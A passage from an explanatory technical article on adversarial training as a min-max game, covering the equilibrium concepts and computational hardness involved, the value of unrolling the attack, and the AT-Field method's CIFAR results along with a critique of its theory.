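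However, *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* (2020) shows that local and global solutions are equivalent for quadratic payoffs, which generally isn't true of other payoffs. In the window game, the best window is not part of a local min-max point. If the attacker can choose only shifts near the right-hand end, the learner gains by moving right, and the same applies on the left. The game has a best network but no local min-max point. This can't happen in ordinary minimisation, because a global minimum is always a local one.

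A local Nash equilibrium can also be arbitrarily far from a true one. *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks* (Oliehoek, Savani and colleagues, 2019) makes this point about generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces data and another tries to distinguish it from real data. The paper notes that more computation may not help, because training takes only small steps.

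Oliehoek and colleagues address the problem of local equilibria by using mixed strategies in a finite game. If a better strategy exists anywhere, a player can gain by moving a small amount of probability onto it, so every local equilibrium is a true equilibrium. But the players still have to find those better strategies, so the method stops at a "resource-bounded Nash equilibrium", in which neither player can find an improvement with the computation it has.

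### How hard is the search?

Jin and colleagues note that finding a global solution is NP-hard in general for both the simultaneous and the sequential game. Ordinary minimisation is also NP-hard in general, and it is the special case of adversarial training with an attack radius of 0.

In ordinary minimisation, gradient descent can find points where the slope is nearly zero in a reasonable number of steps. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis proved in 2021 that constrained min-max problems offer no such guarantee. They studied approximate local solutions, where neither side can gain much by a small change alone. These solutions always exist if the allowed gain is large enough relative to the size of the change, but finding one is PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium in a general finite game. They also showed that any method that can only query the payoff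 and its gradient can need exponentially many queries.

This result concerns the hardest smooth payoffs, so it doesn't show that any particular network is hard to train. The convergence theorem of Jin and colleagues avoids the difficulty by assuming a nearly exact attack, which leaves the learner with an ordinary minimisation problem. That assumption holds for the linear classifiers of Balcan and colleagues, because the attack has a formula. For deep networks, finding the worst attack is itself hard.

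### Can the learner anticipate the attack?

When no formula for the worst attack exists, the learner can use unrolling, which computes the gradient through the steps of the attack. The gradient then includes how the attack changes with the learner's weights.

The quadratic game shows when this helps. Suppose the attacker starts at y = 0 and takes one gradient step of size s, reaching y = 5sx. The table compares the gradient for a learner that treats this attack as fixed with the gradient for one that anticipates it. The learner moves against the gradient, so when x is positive, it moves toward the solution at 0 only if the gradient is positive.

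| Attack | Attack held fixed | Attack anticipated |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak, s = 0.02 | −1.5x | −1.02x |
| Weak, s = 0.06 | −0.5x | 0.82x |
| Exact, s = 0.5 | 10.5x | 10.5x |

Anticipation makes no difference against the exact attack, as Danskin's theorem implies. Against the weak attack, it makes the learner move toward the solution instead of away from it. Against the very weak attack, the learner moves away from the solution even with anticipation, because the reply it correctly predicts does little damage. Unrolling therefore can't replace a strong attack. It also takes extra memory and computation, which the learner could use for a stronger attack.

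Anticipating the attacker's reply can help the learner more when the game is not zero-sum, because the learner can benefit from influencing that reply even if it is exact, as in the spam-filter games.

### Conflicts between training examples

*AT-Field* (Xu, Li and colleagues, AAAI 2026) applies game theory to a different part of training. The players are the training examples, and examples in the same batch share the objective of lowering that batch's loss. But if two examples in different batches look similar to the network and have different labels, an update that lowers the loss on one may raise it on the other. Attacks make this more likely because they move inputs towards other classes.

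AT-Field matches each attacked image with the unaltered training image that looks most similar to the network, and includes both in the same update. The matched images get a tenth of the weight in the loss. Xu and colleagues added the method to TDAT, an existing training method based on fast attacks, and tested ResNet-18 networks:

| | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under 50-step projected gradient descent | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
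|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, TDAT | 82.25% | 55.90% | 48.33% |
| CIFAR-10, AT-Field | 83.07% | 56.73% | 48.58% |
| CIFAR-100, TDAT | 57.32% | 33.06% | 26.61% |
| CIFAR-100, AT-Field | 59.41% | 33.89% | 26.51% |

Ordinary accuracy improved on both datasets, but accuracy under AutoAttack, the strongest test, barely changed. Training required 20% to 50% more computation. The matching seems to matter, because the gains disappeared when Xu and colleagues used random or dissimilar images instead. Giving the matched images half the weight raised ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 87.84% but cut accuracy under AutoAttack to 40.54%.

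The theory behind the method is weaker than the experiments. Xu and colleagues argue that, for small steps, the losses of two batches must either rise and fall together or move in opposite directions, and that in the second case training goes in cycles. This doesn't hold for networks with more than one weight. If two batches have gradients (2, 1) and (−1, 1), they need opposite changes to the first weight, but lowering the second weight reduces both losses. So the argument doesn't prove that ordinary adversarial training fails to converge. AT-Field also leaves the order of play unchanged, since the learner still responds to an attack on its current network.
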